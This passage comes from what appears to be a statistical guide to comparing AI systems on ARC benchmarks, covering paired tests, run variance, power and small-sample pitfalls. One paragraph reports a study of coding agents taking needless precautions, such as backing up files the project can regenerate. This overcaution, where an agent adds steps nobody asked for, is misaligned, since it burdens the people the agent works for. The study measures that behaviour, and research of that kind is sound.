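The distinction between evaluations and training seeds affects one of the main results in Nguyen and Trinh. They continued training NVARC on 1,920 real ARC tasks and report that the average semi-private score rose from 28.96 over four runs to 31.72 over 22 runs. That is good evidence that the new network is better than the old one. But all 22 runs used the same network or slightly earlier versions from the same training, so for the claim that this training method helps, s is still 1. An earlier training attempt on the same tasks, evaluated after half a pass through the data, scored 29.03 in its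 only run, close to the original average. The shorter training may explain that, or the longer attempt may have been lucky. Repeating the longer training several times would help distinguish these explanations.

The same limit applies to the comparison of TRM with and without voting, which used one released version of the network. The 10.75-point gain describes that version well, but a claim about the architecture would need several copies trained with different seeds. Additional seeds are unnecessary when the claim is only about a released model, as with commercial models on a leaderboard, because customers get that exact model.

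### Should a leaderboard run each model only once?

Besides costing less, ARC Prize's single-run rule gives every model the same number of chances, so no company can try repeatedly and keep its best score. A single run's score is also an unbiased estimate of the model's average, and for claims about new tasks, repeats would make it only slightly more precise, as the NVARC figures show.

The missing information matters when two models are close, as with GPT-6.2's two-task lead over Gemini 4 Carbon on ARC-AGI-2. At GPT-6.2's score of 95.8%, the standard deviation between runs could be anything from zero, if the same tasks always fail, to 1.8 points, if every task has the same small chance of failing. At zero, the lead would reappear in every rerun, while at 1.8 points, two identical models would differ by two or more tasks about 60% of the time. The leaderboard doesn't show which is closer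 to the truth.

Cost is a strong objection to repeating runs only for some systems. Few nonprofits would pay for ten ARC-AGI-3 runs of GPT-6 Astra at $17,000 or more each. Running Qwen3.8-27B on all of ARC-AGI-2 costs only $54, based on the ARC Prize figure of $0.45 per task that Nguyen and Trinh cite. Lehmann and Vahdati paid roughly $160, or about $8 per game, for each additional run of the harness they repeated, but they estimate that ten evaluations of all 81 harness versions would have cost about $145,000.

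The other objection is that every run sends hidden tasks to a company's servers. ARC Prize cites cost, staff capacity and exposure as reasons for not testing every model, and all three also count against repeated runs. But ARC Prize already tests many models at several reasoning levels, which sends the tasks out each time. Repeating a run at one level would add about as much exposure as testing another level. Offline solvers don't send the tasks to anyone, and Nguyen and Trinh made 189 offline runs on the semi-private set.

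A reasonable compromise would be to keep the single official run and add a few repeats to measure the noise. ARC Prize could rerun some models on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where exposure isn't a concern, and publish the standard deviation next to the hidden-set scores. Models may vary less on public tasks if they saw them in training, so this figure could understate the variation on the hidden set. To check, ARC Prize could repeat one or two inexpensive models on the hidden set and publish only the number of tasks on which the runs disagreed. That number is enough to estimate the run variance and reveals nothing about the tasks.

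## Test whether one system beats another on the same tasks

Moghe and Chin's pipeline scored 54.75% with one submitted answer and 57.50% with two. The second answer solved 11 more of the 400 tasks and couldn't lose any, so it helped on this set. But the 95% intervals, 49.75% to 59.50% for one answer and 52.75% to 62.50% for two, overlap for most of their length. Someone who looked only at the overlap would conclude that the second answer made no clear difference.

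Each of these intervals accounts for how a score might change with a different set of tasks, but both systems were scored on the same set. If that set happens to be hard, both scores fall and the difference between them may hardly change. A comparison should therefore use a paired test, which starts from the difference between the systems on each task.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

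The overlap rule is too strict even for systems tested on separate sets of tasks. If two scores each have a standard error of 4.5 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 17.6 points apart. But the standard error of the difference is 4.5 × √2 = 6.4 points, so a gap of 12.5 points is enough to give p below 0.05.

When the systems share their tasks, the rule also ignores how far their successes coincide. Suppose system A solves 72 of 120 single-input tasks (60%) and system B solves 60 (50%). These totals are compatible with very different results task by task:

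| | Nearly the same tasks | Some overlap | Unrelated successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Only A solves | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Only B solves | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Neither solves | 48 | 42 | 24 |
| Difference, 95% interval (points) | 4.6 to 15.4 | 2.2 to 17.8 | −2.5 to 22.5 |
| p-value (exact test, below) | 0.0005 | 0.023 | 0.16 |

A leads B by 10 points in every column. In the first column, A solves every task that B solves plus 12 more, which would rarely happen by chance. In the last column, each system solves many tasks that the other fails, so a lead of 12 tasks could easily be luck.

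Tasks that both systems solve, or both fail, contribute zero to the difference. The information about which system is better comes from the **discordant tasks**, which only one of them solves. If A alone solves b tasks, B alone solves c, and the set has N tasks, the difference in scores is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

The task set measures the difference between two systems more precisely when fewer tasks are discordant, meaning solved by only one of the systems. The unpaired formula takes the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, so it gives the interval in the last column regardless of how much the systems' results actually overlapped.

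### Three paired procedures

**McNemar's exact test** checks whether the discordant tasks split more unevenly than coin tosses would. It is named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who published the underlying idea in 1947.

1. Sort the tasks into four groups, as in the table: both systems solve, only A, only B, neither.
2. Set aside the first and last groups, and count b and c.
3. If the systems are equally good, a discordant task is as likely to favour one as the other. Calculate the probability that b + c fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as b to c, in either direction.

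With c as the smaller count and n = b + c, the formula is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ,

with any result above 1 set to 1. For 18 tasks against 6, the sum is 190,051 and 2²⁴ is 16,777,216, so p = 0.023.

The test needs a pass or a fail for each task, so it can't use partial credit. It also doesn't measure the size of the difference.

**The paired bootstrap** gives an interval for the size of the difference between the two systems' scores. It works like the bootstrap for a single score, except that each card now holds both systems' results.

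1. Write both systems' results for a task on one card.
2. Redraw the cards as before, calculate both scores on the drawn tasks with the official rule, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 10,000 differences. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

The common mistake is to redraw the tasks separately for each system. That breaks the pairs and brings back the wider unpaired interval.

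**The paired permutation test** gives a p-value for any kind of score. If the two systems are interchangeable, it shouldn't matter which result on a task is labeled A and which is labeled B.

1. Calculate the observed difference in scores.
2. For each task, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two systems' results for that task. On tails, leave them alone.
3. Recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and count how often the difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Add 1 to the count and divide by 10,001.

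Swapping the results on a task that both systems solved or both failed changes nothing, so for pass/fail results only the discordant tasks matter here too. If the permutation test uses every possible combination of swaps instead of a random 10,000, it gives exactly the same p-value as McNemar's test. Unlike McNemar's test, it also handles half credit for a two-input task or a system's average over several runs.

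In practice, a report needs the difference with its paired bootstrap interval, plus a p-value from one of the two tests.

### When the procedures disagree

The interval and the p-value usually lead to the same conclusion when there are dozens of discordant tasks. If there are only a few, the bootstrap tends to understate the uncertainty, because it assumes those few tasks accurately reflect how often the systems differ.

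When Moghe and Chin removed the revision step from their pipeline, the score fell by 0.75 points, with a paired interval for the change of −2.00 to +0.25. The change was negative in 95% of the bootstrap samples, but 0.75 points is a net loss of only three tasks. Even if the full pipeline had solved three tasks that the reduced version missed, and missed none that it solved, the exact test would give p = 0.25. Any other split with the same net loss gives a higher p-value. Moghe and Chin sensibly call this directional evidence.

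Moghe and Chin also repeated their main comparison with a second model, Qwen3-235B, on 99 tasks. The orchestrator, their more elaborate system, gained 6.06 points over the pipeline, with an interval of 0.00 to 12.12. The net gain of six tasks and the width of the interval fit a split in which about eight tasks were solved only by the orchestrator and two only by the pipeline. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.11 for that split, higher than the roughly 0.05 that an interval just touching zero suggests. They attribute the weak result to the small subset, which may be right, but the data are also compatible with a much smaller gain on Qwen.

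The disagreement can be larger when two procedures count different things. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) tested whether emotional wording makes language models worse at reasoning. They rewrote each problem in six emotional tones without changing its content, and compared accuracy on the rewritten and original versions. One of their problem sets was ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI that is unrelated to ARC-AGI.

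On 200 of these questions, the small model Llama-3.2-3B fell from 80.5% to an average of 76.4% across the six tones. The bootstrap interval for the drop was −0.5 to 8.5 points, which includes zero, while McNemar's test gave p = 0.002. Dokme and colleagues explain that McNemar's test can be more powerful because it uses only the discordant pairs.

That explanation can't account for a gap this large. A drop of 4.1 points on 200 questions is a net loss of about eight. Even if every change had been for the worse, their formula would give p of about 0.004, so 200 pairs can't produce 0.002. A p of 0.002 does fit if the test counted each question's six versions as separate pairs, giving 1,200 pairs, about 250 of them discordant. A bootstrap that also treated those 1,200 pairs as independent would have given an interval of roughly 1.5 to 6.7 points, in agreement with McNemar's test.

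The two procedures therefore seem to use different units of analysis. Six versions of one question share its content and difficulty, so the bootstrap over 200 questions is the better guide to how the model would do on new questions.

### A clear gain: 45 tasks against 6

In their main comparison, Moghe and Chin's orchestrator solved 269 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks (67.25%) and the pipeline solved 230 (57.50%). The orchestrator alone solved 45 tasks. Since its total is 39 higher, the pipeline alone must have solved 6:

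| | Pipeline solves | Pipeline fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator solves** | 224 | 45 |
| **Orchestrator fails** | 6 | 125 |

If each of the 51 discordant tasks were a coin toss, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 100 million attempts.

For the size of the gain, we can compare the paired and unpaired intervals. The unpaired standard error is

√(0.575 × 0.425/400 + 0.6725 × 0.3275/400) = 3.4 points,

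which gives an interval of 3.1 to 16.4 points around the gain of 9.75. The paired formula gives √(51 − 39²/400)/400 = 1.7 points and an interval of 6.4 to 13.1. Moghe and Chin's paired bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples, gives almost the same result: 6.50 to 13.25.

Both intervals exclude zero, so pairing doesn't change the conclusion here, but it makes the interval about half as wide. An unpaired comparison would have needed nearly 1,600 tasks to be as precise. The narrower interval helps someone decide whether the orchestrator is worth $0.62 per task instead of $0.25. A gain of 3 points might not justify the extra cost, and the paired interval makes a gain that small implausible.

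Moghe and Chin report a larger benefit from pairing than this. They compare their paired half-width of 3.38 points with 9.25 points, the sum of the half-widths of the two separate intervals. Adding the half-widths repeats the error of the overlap rule, because two independent errors are rarely both extreme in opposite directions. The correct unpaired half-width is 6.7 points.

The pipeline's interval ends at 62.50% and the orchestrator's begins at 62.75%, so the overlap rule barely detected this gain. If the orchestrator had solved two fewer tasks, the intervals would have overlapped, although the paired evidence would have been nearly as strong.

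### An unclear gain: 31 tasks against 23

In the second case, *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid compare a TRM hybrid with the original TRM on the same 400 tasks and conclude that the hybrid has better coverage. They report that at ranked pass@5, the hybrid solves 31 puzzles that TRM misses, and TRM solves 23 that the hybrid misses.

For 54 discordant puzzles split 31 to 23, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.34. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven in about a third of comparisons. The paired interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 5.6 points, so the data are compatible with either a useful gain or a small loss.

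Before relying on such counts, it is worth checking them against the published scores. A net gain of 8 puzzles in 400 is 2.0 points, but the paper's table has the hybrid at 51.88% and TRM at 49.25%, a difference of 2.63 points or 10½ puzzles. The half puzzles are a clue. Nineteen of the 400 puzzles have two test inputs, which makes 419 inputs in total, and the paper scores each input independently. Two readings would reconcile the figures:

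- The counts of 31 and 23 refer to fully solved puzzles, and the hybrid also half-solves five more of the two-input puzzles than TRM does. That gives 8 + 5/2 = 10½.
- The counts refer to test inputs, although the paper calls them puzzles. The hybrid would then be 13 inputs ahead on the single-input puzzles and 5 inputs behind on the others, which gives 13 − 5/2 = 10½.

The first reading assumes less of a coincidence, but the same passage of the paper divides the 419 inputs by difficulty, which supports the second. The choice hardly affects the conclusion, because even a split of 33 to 22, a slightly larger gain than the table shows, has a p-value of about 0.18.

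The claim of better coverage doesn't rest on pass@5 alone, and the other values of k lead to different conclusions. At pass@2, the hybrid's lead of 2.00 points is again about 8 tasks. A lead of that size would reach p below 0.05 only if the two models disagreed on no more than 12 tasks, which is very unlikely when they disagree on 54 at pass@5. At pass@100 and pass@1000, the lead grows to 19 and 17 tasks. If the models disagreed on about 55 tasks there too, the p-values would be around 0.02 and 0.03. Coverage properly refers to these large values of k, so the claim may well be right about the two networks that Wang and Reid trained, and the discordant counts at pass@100 would settle it. (Testing six values of k also gives chance more opportunities.)

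The evidence for an improvement in the official score is much weaker. The two-point gain at pass@2, which Wang and Reid present as a main result, is small enough that it could easily disappear on another 400 tasks.

Wang and Reid have some evidence that the hybrid's lead wasn't luck. The hybrid moved ahead at pass@2 and pass@100 after the first few passes through the data and stayed ahead, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the last saved version. But successive versions of a network share most of their learning, and all of them were tested on the same 400 tasks. The lead would also have persisted if those tasks happened to suit the hybrid or if its training began with a lucky seed, so the training curves are no substitute for more tasks or more trained copies.

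The candidate grids provide a better argument for the coverage claim. The hybrid produced 27% more distinct grids per puzzle than TRM, and its most popular grid received 33% of the votes, compared with 41% for TRM. A model that spreads its votes over more grids has more chances to include the right one, which may explain why the hybrid's lead is larger at high k.

Two runs of the same system can solve different tasks. In the study by Beger and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 39 tasks only in one of its two runs and 42 only in the other. McNemar's test gives p of about 0.8, as expected for two runs of the same model. So the partly different sets of puzzles solved by the hybrid and TRM aren't enough to show that the two designs have complementary strengths, which Wang and Reid also infer from them. Wang and Reid would need to show that the two systems' results differ on more puzzles than those of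 two copies of TRM trained with different seeds.

### Average the runs within each task first

If each system has run several times, entering every run as a new pair can make the p-value too small because, as with a single score, repeated runs add no new tasks. Suppose A alone solves 9 tasks and B alone solves 4, which gives p = 0.27. If two more runs produce exactly the same results, entering all three gives 27 against 12, and p falls to about 0.02.

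The remedy is to reduce each task to a single number:

1. For each system, average the task's score over all its runs.
2. Subtract B's average from A's. A task that A solves in three of three runs and B in one of three gets a difference of ⅔.
3. Apply the paired bootstrap or the permutation test to the N differences. When a task is redrawn or swapped, all its runs move together.

The gain is the average of the differences, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. The systems don't need the same number of runs. McNemar's test no longer applies because the averages are fractions.

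Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure in *ParanoiaEval* to study whether coding agents take needless precautions, such as backing up files that the project can regenerate. They wrote two versions of each of 200 tasks. One version contains a fact that makes a certain precaution unnecessary, and the other omits or reverses that fact. Each agent worked on each version three times. The study compares task versions instead of systems, but the statistics are the same. They average the three yes-or-no verdicts within each version, subtract one average from the other, and redraw complete task pairs 10,000 times. Their permutation test swaps all three runs of one version with all three runs of the other.

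The agent based on GPT-5.5 took the precaution in 45.2% of runs without the fact and in 25.5% with it, a reduction of 19.7 points (interval 12.9 to 26.5). Its three runs separately gave reductions of 20, 22 and 17 points. For another agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the single-run estimates ranged from 26 to 34.5 points, so a study with one run could have reported a noticeably different effect.

The p-value and the interval for the GPT-5.5 agent come from the same data and should roughly agree, but they differ widely. The p-value is 0.012 after an adjustment for testing eight agents. The interval puts the estimate almost six standard errors above zero, and at that distance a permutation test should give a p-value far below 0.001, even after the adjustment. One of the two calculations probably contains an error or uses a different unit, but the method is still the right one to copy.

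Repeated runs also allow a narrower claim, that A beats B on exactly these tasks. The relevant standard error then comes from the run variance alone. With R_A and R_B as the two systems' run variances and K_A and K_B as their numbers of runs, it is

√((R_A/K_A + R_B/K_B)/N).

If two systems vary as much between runs as GPT-5.4 did in the study by Beger and colleagues (R = 0.101), and each is run once on 400 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 points from this variation alone. A gap of less than about 4.4 points could therefore disappear in a rerun on the same tasks.

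### Run the tests on released results

Anyone can use the public task scores described in ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* to compare commercial models without paying for a single model call. A comparison of two models takes five steps:

1. Choose one result for each model, with its reasoning level, before looking at the scores.
2. Match the two lists by task identifier, and keep ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 apart.
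3. Find any tasks that are missing from one list. Either count them as wrong, as the leaderboard does, or remove them from both lists, and state which. If the choice changes the conclusion, report both results.
4. Recalculate each model's total and compare it with the published score. A mismatch usually means that the counting rule is different.
5. Subtract the scores task by task, then run the paired bootstrap and the permutation test. If there is no partial credit, the four counts and McNemar's test are enough.

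The response table from Stanford AIMS Lab saves some of this work, but it has 526 items while the two public evaluation sets have 520 tasks, so some items are not simply tasks from those sets. Its scale runs from 0 to 1, and its key includes a category for unobserved results. A user therefore needs to work out what each row represents and which results are missing before counting discordant tasks. The table's 80 test-takers also make 3,160 pairs, and testing them all will produce many "significant" differences by chance.

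For ARC-AGI-3, a paired test should compare the two systems' scores game by game, for the same reason that a bootstrap has to resample whole games. ARC Prize publishes replays of models playing individual games, which help explain why one system got further than another.

A paired result on public tasks may not hold for new ones, because one of the models may have seen more of the public tasks in training. The test would then correctly detect a difference that has little to do with solving new puzzles.

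For the hidden sets, outsiders have only the totals, such as GPT-6.2's credit for 115 of the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and Gemini 4 Carbon's for 113. An unpaired comparison of these totals gives a lead of 1.7 percentage points, with an interval of about −3.8 to 7.2. A paired test isn't possible without also knowing how many tasks both models solved. Because systems tend to find the same tasks hard, the unpaired interval is usually too wide, so a gap that is clear from the totals would normally be even clearer in a paired test.

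Even without access to the hidden tasks, we can use the totals to work out the range of results a paired test could give. If we ignore partial credit, GPT-6.2 failed 5 tasks and Gemini failed 7. In the case most favourable to GPT-6.2, its 5 failures are all among Gemini's 7, so the tasks that only one model solved split 2 to 0, with p = 0.5. If the two models have no failures in common, the split is 7 to 5, with p = 0.77. The lead is therefore not significant under any overlap.

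When both scores are near the middle of the scale, the limits on the p-value are too far apart to be useful. If two systems solve 72 and 60 of 120 tasks, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.29. ARC Prize could resolve this without revealing any tasks by publishing how many hidden tasks both models solved, for pairs of models with similar scores. That number and the two totals are enough to fill in the whole two-by-two table.

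## Work out what a small evaluation can detect

The hybrid model solved 31 tasks that TRM missed, and TRM solved 23 that the hybrid missed, but the difference wasn't significant. The two models may be equally good, or 400 tasks may have been too few to show a real difference. **Statistical power** is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means they accept a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of that size.

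### The smallest detectable difference

Suppose two systems run once on the same N tasks, and a share d of the tasks is discordant (solved by only one system). If the systems' scores are close, the difference between them has a standard error of about √(d/N). An observed difference needs to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. To reach significance in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

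smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d/N).

Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, derives the same formula from McNemar's test.

| Comparison | Tasks | Discordant | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems on an ARC-AGI-2 set | 120 | 20% | 11.4 points |
| TRM and the hybrid, top five answers | 400 | 13.5% | 5.1 points |
| The same pair, to detect 2 points | about 2,650 | 13.5% | 2 points |

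The hybrid led by 2 points under the official metric. If about 13.5% of tasks are discordant under that metric too, confirming a lead that size would take about 2,650 tasks. The two public evaluation sets together have 520.

The name "smallest detectable difference" is slightly misleading, because smaller differences sometimes reach significance. For example, a lead of 4 points is significant when 54 of 400 tasks are discordant and split 35 to 19. But the test will miss true differences this small more than 20% of the time, which falls short of the 80% target for detecting them.

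The formula requires a value for d before the experiment, and results from similar systems are a reasonable guide. Moghe and Chin's two systems disagreed on 12.75% of tasks, and two runs of GPT-5.4 on the stricter exercises by Beger and colleagues disagreed on 20%. A pilot can also estimate d, but only roughly. If 10 of 50 pilot tasks are discordant, the true share could be from 11% to 33%, so the detectable difference on 120 tasks could be from 9 to 15 points.

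*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses a more general version of the formula to recommend at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations. In the example behind this recommendation, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The example contains a small arithmetic error, because its assumptions imply a variance of 1/12, not 1/9. Correcting it lowers the requirement to 727 questions, which is still six times the size of an ARC-AGI-2 set.

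### At least six discordant tasks

The formula is an approximation and becomes inaccurate when few tasks are discordant. McNemar's exact test treats each discordant task as a fair coin toss, and five tosses come up all heads or all tails with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. The test therefore can't reach p below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant tasks.

| Discordant tasks | Least one-sided split with p below 0.05 | p-value |
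|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 |
| 24 | 18 to 6 | 0.023 |

A lead of fewer than six tasks can therefore never be significant in this test, however the two systems' results overlap. Six tasks are 5 percentage points on a set of 120 and 12 on a set of 50. A reader can apply this rule to a leaderboard without task-level data, as long as each task is scored as a pass or a fail.

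GPT-6.2, at the top of the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, lost the equivalent of five tasks on the semi-private set. If those were five whole tasks, even a later model with a perfect score would lead by only five, with p = 0.0625. Under this rule, a single run on this set could not show that any model is better than GPT-6.2.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, has a similar limit within each language. It uses a stricter 1% significance level, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42. With about 26 items per language and 25% of them discordant, the formula gives a detectable difference of 34 points. But two systems that disagree on 25% of items can't be more than 25 points apart, so the test can't realistically reach 80% power, and *PolyRoute* sensibly doesn't rank systems by language.

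### Pilots of 10 to 50 tasks

Teams often try a new method on a few tasks before paying for a full run. The table gives the range of true success rates consistent with such a pilot's result. It also gives the number of discordant tasks expected when two systems disagree on 20% of tasks.

| Tasks | If it solves none, the true rate could be as high as | If it solves half, the 95% interval is | Expected discordant tasks |
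|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 24% to 76% | 2 |
| 20 | 17% | 30% to 70% | 4 |
| 30 | 12% | 33% to 67% | 6 |
| 50 | 7% | 37% to 63% | 10 |

The second column comes from an exact calculation: a system that solves 17% of such tasks will fail all of the first 20 with probability 0.83²⁰, or about one time in 40. (The Wilson formula gives almost the same limit, 16%.) *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a regularly updated survey of ARC research, reports that the second-placed team in the 2025 competition scored 16.53%. That team's system would have had about a 3% chance of solving none of the tasks in a pilot of 20 drawn at random from the same source, so a team that drops a method after 0 out of 20 may be dropping one that would have won a prize.

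Pilots of up to 30 tasks are nearly useless for comparing two systems unless the difference is enormous, because they usually produce too few discordant tasks to detect a difference, or barely enough. They are good for finding bugs and estimating the cost of a full run.

### Why significant results from small tests are too large

A test with little power also usually overestimates any difference it finds significant, because only an unusually lucky result could have passed the threshold.

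Suppose system A is truly 4 points better than system B, and they disagree on 20% of tasks. On a set of 120, this makes 24 discordant tasks, and each has a 60% chance of favouring A. A significant result for A requires a split of at least 18 to 6, which is a lead of 12 tasks or 10 points. So every significant result in A's favour will overstate the true difference by a factor of at least 2.5. The table repeats the calculation for larger sets:

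| Tasks | Lead needed for significance | Chance of a significant lead | Average lead when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10.0 points | 10% | 11.0 points |
| 400 | 5.0 points | 37% | 6.3 points |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 98% | 4.1 points |

If ten teams each tested a real 4-point improvement on 120 tasks, about one would find a significant gain. If only that team published, readers would see an 11-point improvement. The published p-value would be correct, and readers would find no sign of the exaggeration in the paper.

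Lin's study shows how unstable small-sample estimates can be, although its tasks are questions about long videos rather than ARC tasks. Lin compared ways of choosing eight frames from a video to show to a model. Lin's own method beat evenly spaced frames by 3.5 points on the first 200 questions, but by only 1.2 points on all 900. With speech transcripts added, the method's lead was 6.5 points on the 200 questions and 1.7 on the 900.

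Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 from the 900 results. The 1.2-point lead reversed in 35.8% of them, and only 2.8% showed a significant difference. Random subsets often produced leads as large as 3.5 points, so Lin concludes that the larger estimates on the first 200 questions were sampling noise. Chance is enough to explain those estimates, but Lin had also developed the method on the same 200 questions, so some of the extra gain may have come from tuning.

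### Divide a fixed budget between tasks and runs

More runs and more tasks both increase power, but they reduce different parts of the uncertainty. In Miller's version of the formula, the discordant share splits into two parts. One is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the systems, W. The other is the sum of their run variances, R_A + R_B, which repeated runs can reduce. With K runs of each system,

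smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √((W + (R_A + R_B)/K)/N).

For an example, take two systems that vary between runs as much as NVARC did on ARC-AGI-2, where the standard deviation was 1.94 points on 120 tasks. Each then has a run variance of about 0.045. If single runs of the two systems disagree on 20% of tasks, run variation accounts for 0.09 of that 0.20, which leaves 0.11 for W. With a budget of 400 answers per system, the team has these options:

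| Tasks | Runs of each system | Detectable difference for new tasks | Detectable difference for the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 200 | 2 | 7.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 400 | 1 | 6.3 points | 4.2 points |

A team should run all the available tasks of the same kind before it repeats any. If it has tested 100 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, it will learn much more from running the other 300 than from running the first 100 three more times.

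ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have few public tasks, and a team that has used them all can detect smaller differences only by repeating runs. On 120 tasks, running each system five times instead of once would lower the smallest detectable difference for new tasks from 11.4 to 9.1 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 8.5. If the team only wants to know which system is better on those 120 tasks, five runs would lower the smallest detectable difference from 7.7 to 3.4 points.

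For this narrower question, if both systems have about the same standard deviation between runs, the detectable difference is roughly four times that standard deviation, divided by √K. The ARC-AGI-3 harness that Lehmann and Vahdati ran ten times had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. Comparing two such harnesses with one run each could reliably detect only a 16-point difference on those 20 games, while ten runs each could detect 5 points. At about $160 per run, the second comparison would cost $3,200. The algorithmic-debugging system in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* varies much less between runs. Its largest setting had an average standard deviation of 0.67 points over ten runs with two Gemini models, so single runs could detect a difference of about 2.6 points on the same tasks.

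*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes choosing K by running a model ten times on 100 random items, then picking a value large enough that the run variance divided by K is much smaller than the variance between items. This pilot takes 1,000 answers, more than eight full runs of an ARC-AGI-2 set. Two full runs give a first estimate of the run variance with fewer answers.

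Lowering the model's temperature to make its answers more consistent is a poor substitute for more runs. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets half the questions right and the rest wrong on every run. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The team is also testing a different configuration.

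### What generated variants can and can't add

Programs can generate new input and output grids for existing ARC tasks. Beger and colleagues discuss two collections of these generators, RE-ARC and ARC-GEN, for the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Ten variants of each of 120 tasks would give a team 1,200 items to test.

But it would still have only 120 rules, so the N in the formula stays at 120, as it does with repeated runs. Miller reports a comparable case from MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62.

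Variants do help show whether a system can apply a rule to more than one grid, and they make it less likely that the system has just memorised the published answer. They also give a more precise success rate for each rule, which helps when comparing systems on a fixed set of rules.

A generator can also change the task unintentionally. In one training task, every grid has three rows of three cells, and the position of the single grey cell in a row determines the row's colour. ARC-GEN keeps this format. RE-ARC produces wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region that contains the unusual cell. Beger and colleagues point out that the wider rule is consistent with the demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to infer it from them. A failure on such a variant may therefore reflect the generator more than the system. Teams should check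 that people who have seen only the original demonstrations can solve the variants.

### Minimum sizes for ARC results

Vahdati and colleagues chart the best ARC results over time, including only results from at least 100 tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and at least 50 for ARC-AGI-2. If two systems disagree on 20% of tasks, the smallest detectable difference is 12.5 points with 100 tasks and 17.7 points with 50. These minimums are enough to track progress from 20% to 90% over several years, but far too low to rank systems with similar scores. Four of the included ARC-AGI-1 systems scored between 77.1% and 80% on 100 tasks, a spread of fewer than three tasks.

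The lower minimum for ARC-AGI-2 is harder to justify statistically. Many systems scored very low on it, and comparing systems with so few successes takes more tasks. For example, if two systems solve two and five of 50 tasks (4% and 10%), they have at most seven discordant tasks between them.

An evaluation needs some minimum number of tasks. Vahdati and colleagues found that many well-known ARC scores above 80% came from fewer than ten tasks. Eight correct answers out of nine give a score of 89%, with a Wilson interval of 57% to 98%. Across their survey, results from fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for larger evaluations. They attribute the gap to small samples and selected tasks, but sample size alone can't raise the average by 27 points, because small random samples produce scores that are too low as often as too high. Researchers may have picked easier tasks or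 published only their better results. Systems that are expensive to run may also be stronger and more likely to be tested on few tasks.

Because of the provider's rate limits, Moghe and Chin checked Qwen3-235B on only 99 tasks, close to the 100-task minimum. About 10% of these were discordant, so the detectable difference was about 9 points. If the true gain on Qwen is 6 points, about what they observed, it would be significant in only a little more than a third of tests this size, and reaching 80% power would take more than 200 tasks. The inconclusive result is therefore not evidence against the orchestrator. On the same 99 tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 10.10 points, with an interval of 3.03 to 17.17. This confirms that the orchestrator helps DeepSeek, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain.

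### What small evaluations can establish

A small evaluation can show that a capability exists. Blind guessing almost never solves an ARC task, so one correct answer to an unpublished task is good evidence that the system can solve at least some tasks of that kind. When GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game, it showed that this could be done, but not how often. A system that solves 1 task out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 24%.

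Small evaluations can confirm very large differences. If one system solves 12 of 20 tasks and another solves only 2 of those 12 and no others, the discordant tasks split 10 to 0 and p is 0.002.

Beger and colleagues, for example, wrote 50 new tasks by hand, a set they call P-ARC. The five models they tested passed all five exercises on 21% to 58% of the public training tasks, but on only 1% to 8% of the new ones. For a score of 8% on 50 tasks, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 19%, which is below the lowest score on the public tasks. Fifty tasks are therefore enough to show that all five models do much worse on P-ARC. We can't tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar tasks and how much from harder ones, since Beger and colleagues estimate that P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1. Fifty tasks are also too few to rank the models, because the gap between 8% and 1% is less than four tasks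 per run.

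## Allow for choosing the best of many results

If a team runs one system five times and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be higher than the system's true average, because the highest score tends to come from a lucky run. Averaging the scores over many runs cancels out most of the luck.

Even with only two runs, reporting the better one tends to inflate the score. Suppose each run is equally likely to land 2 points above or 2 points below the system's average. The better run is 2 points too high unless both land below the average, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, it is (¾ × 2) − (¼ × 2) = 1 point too high.

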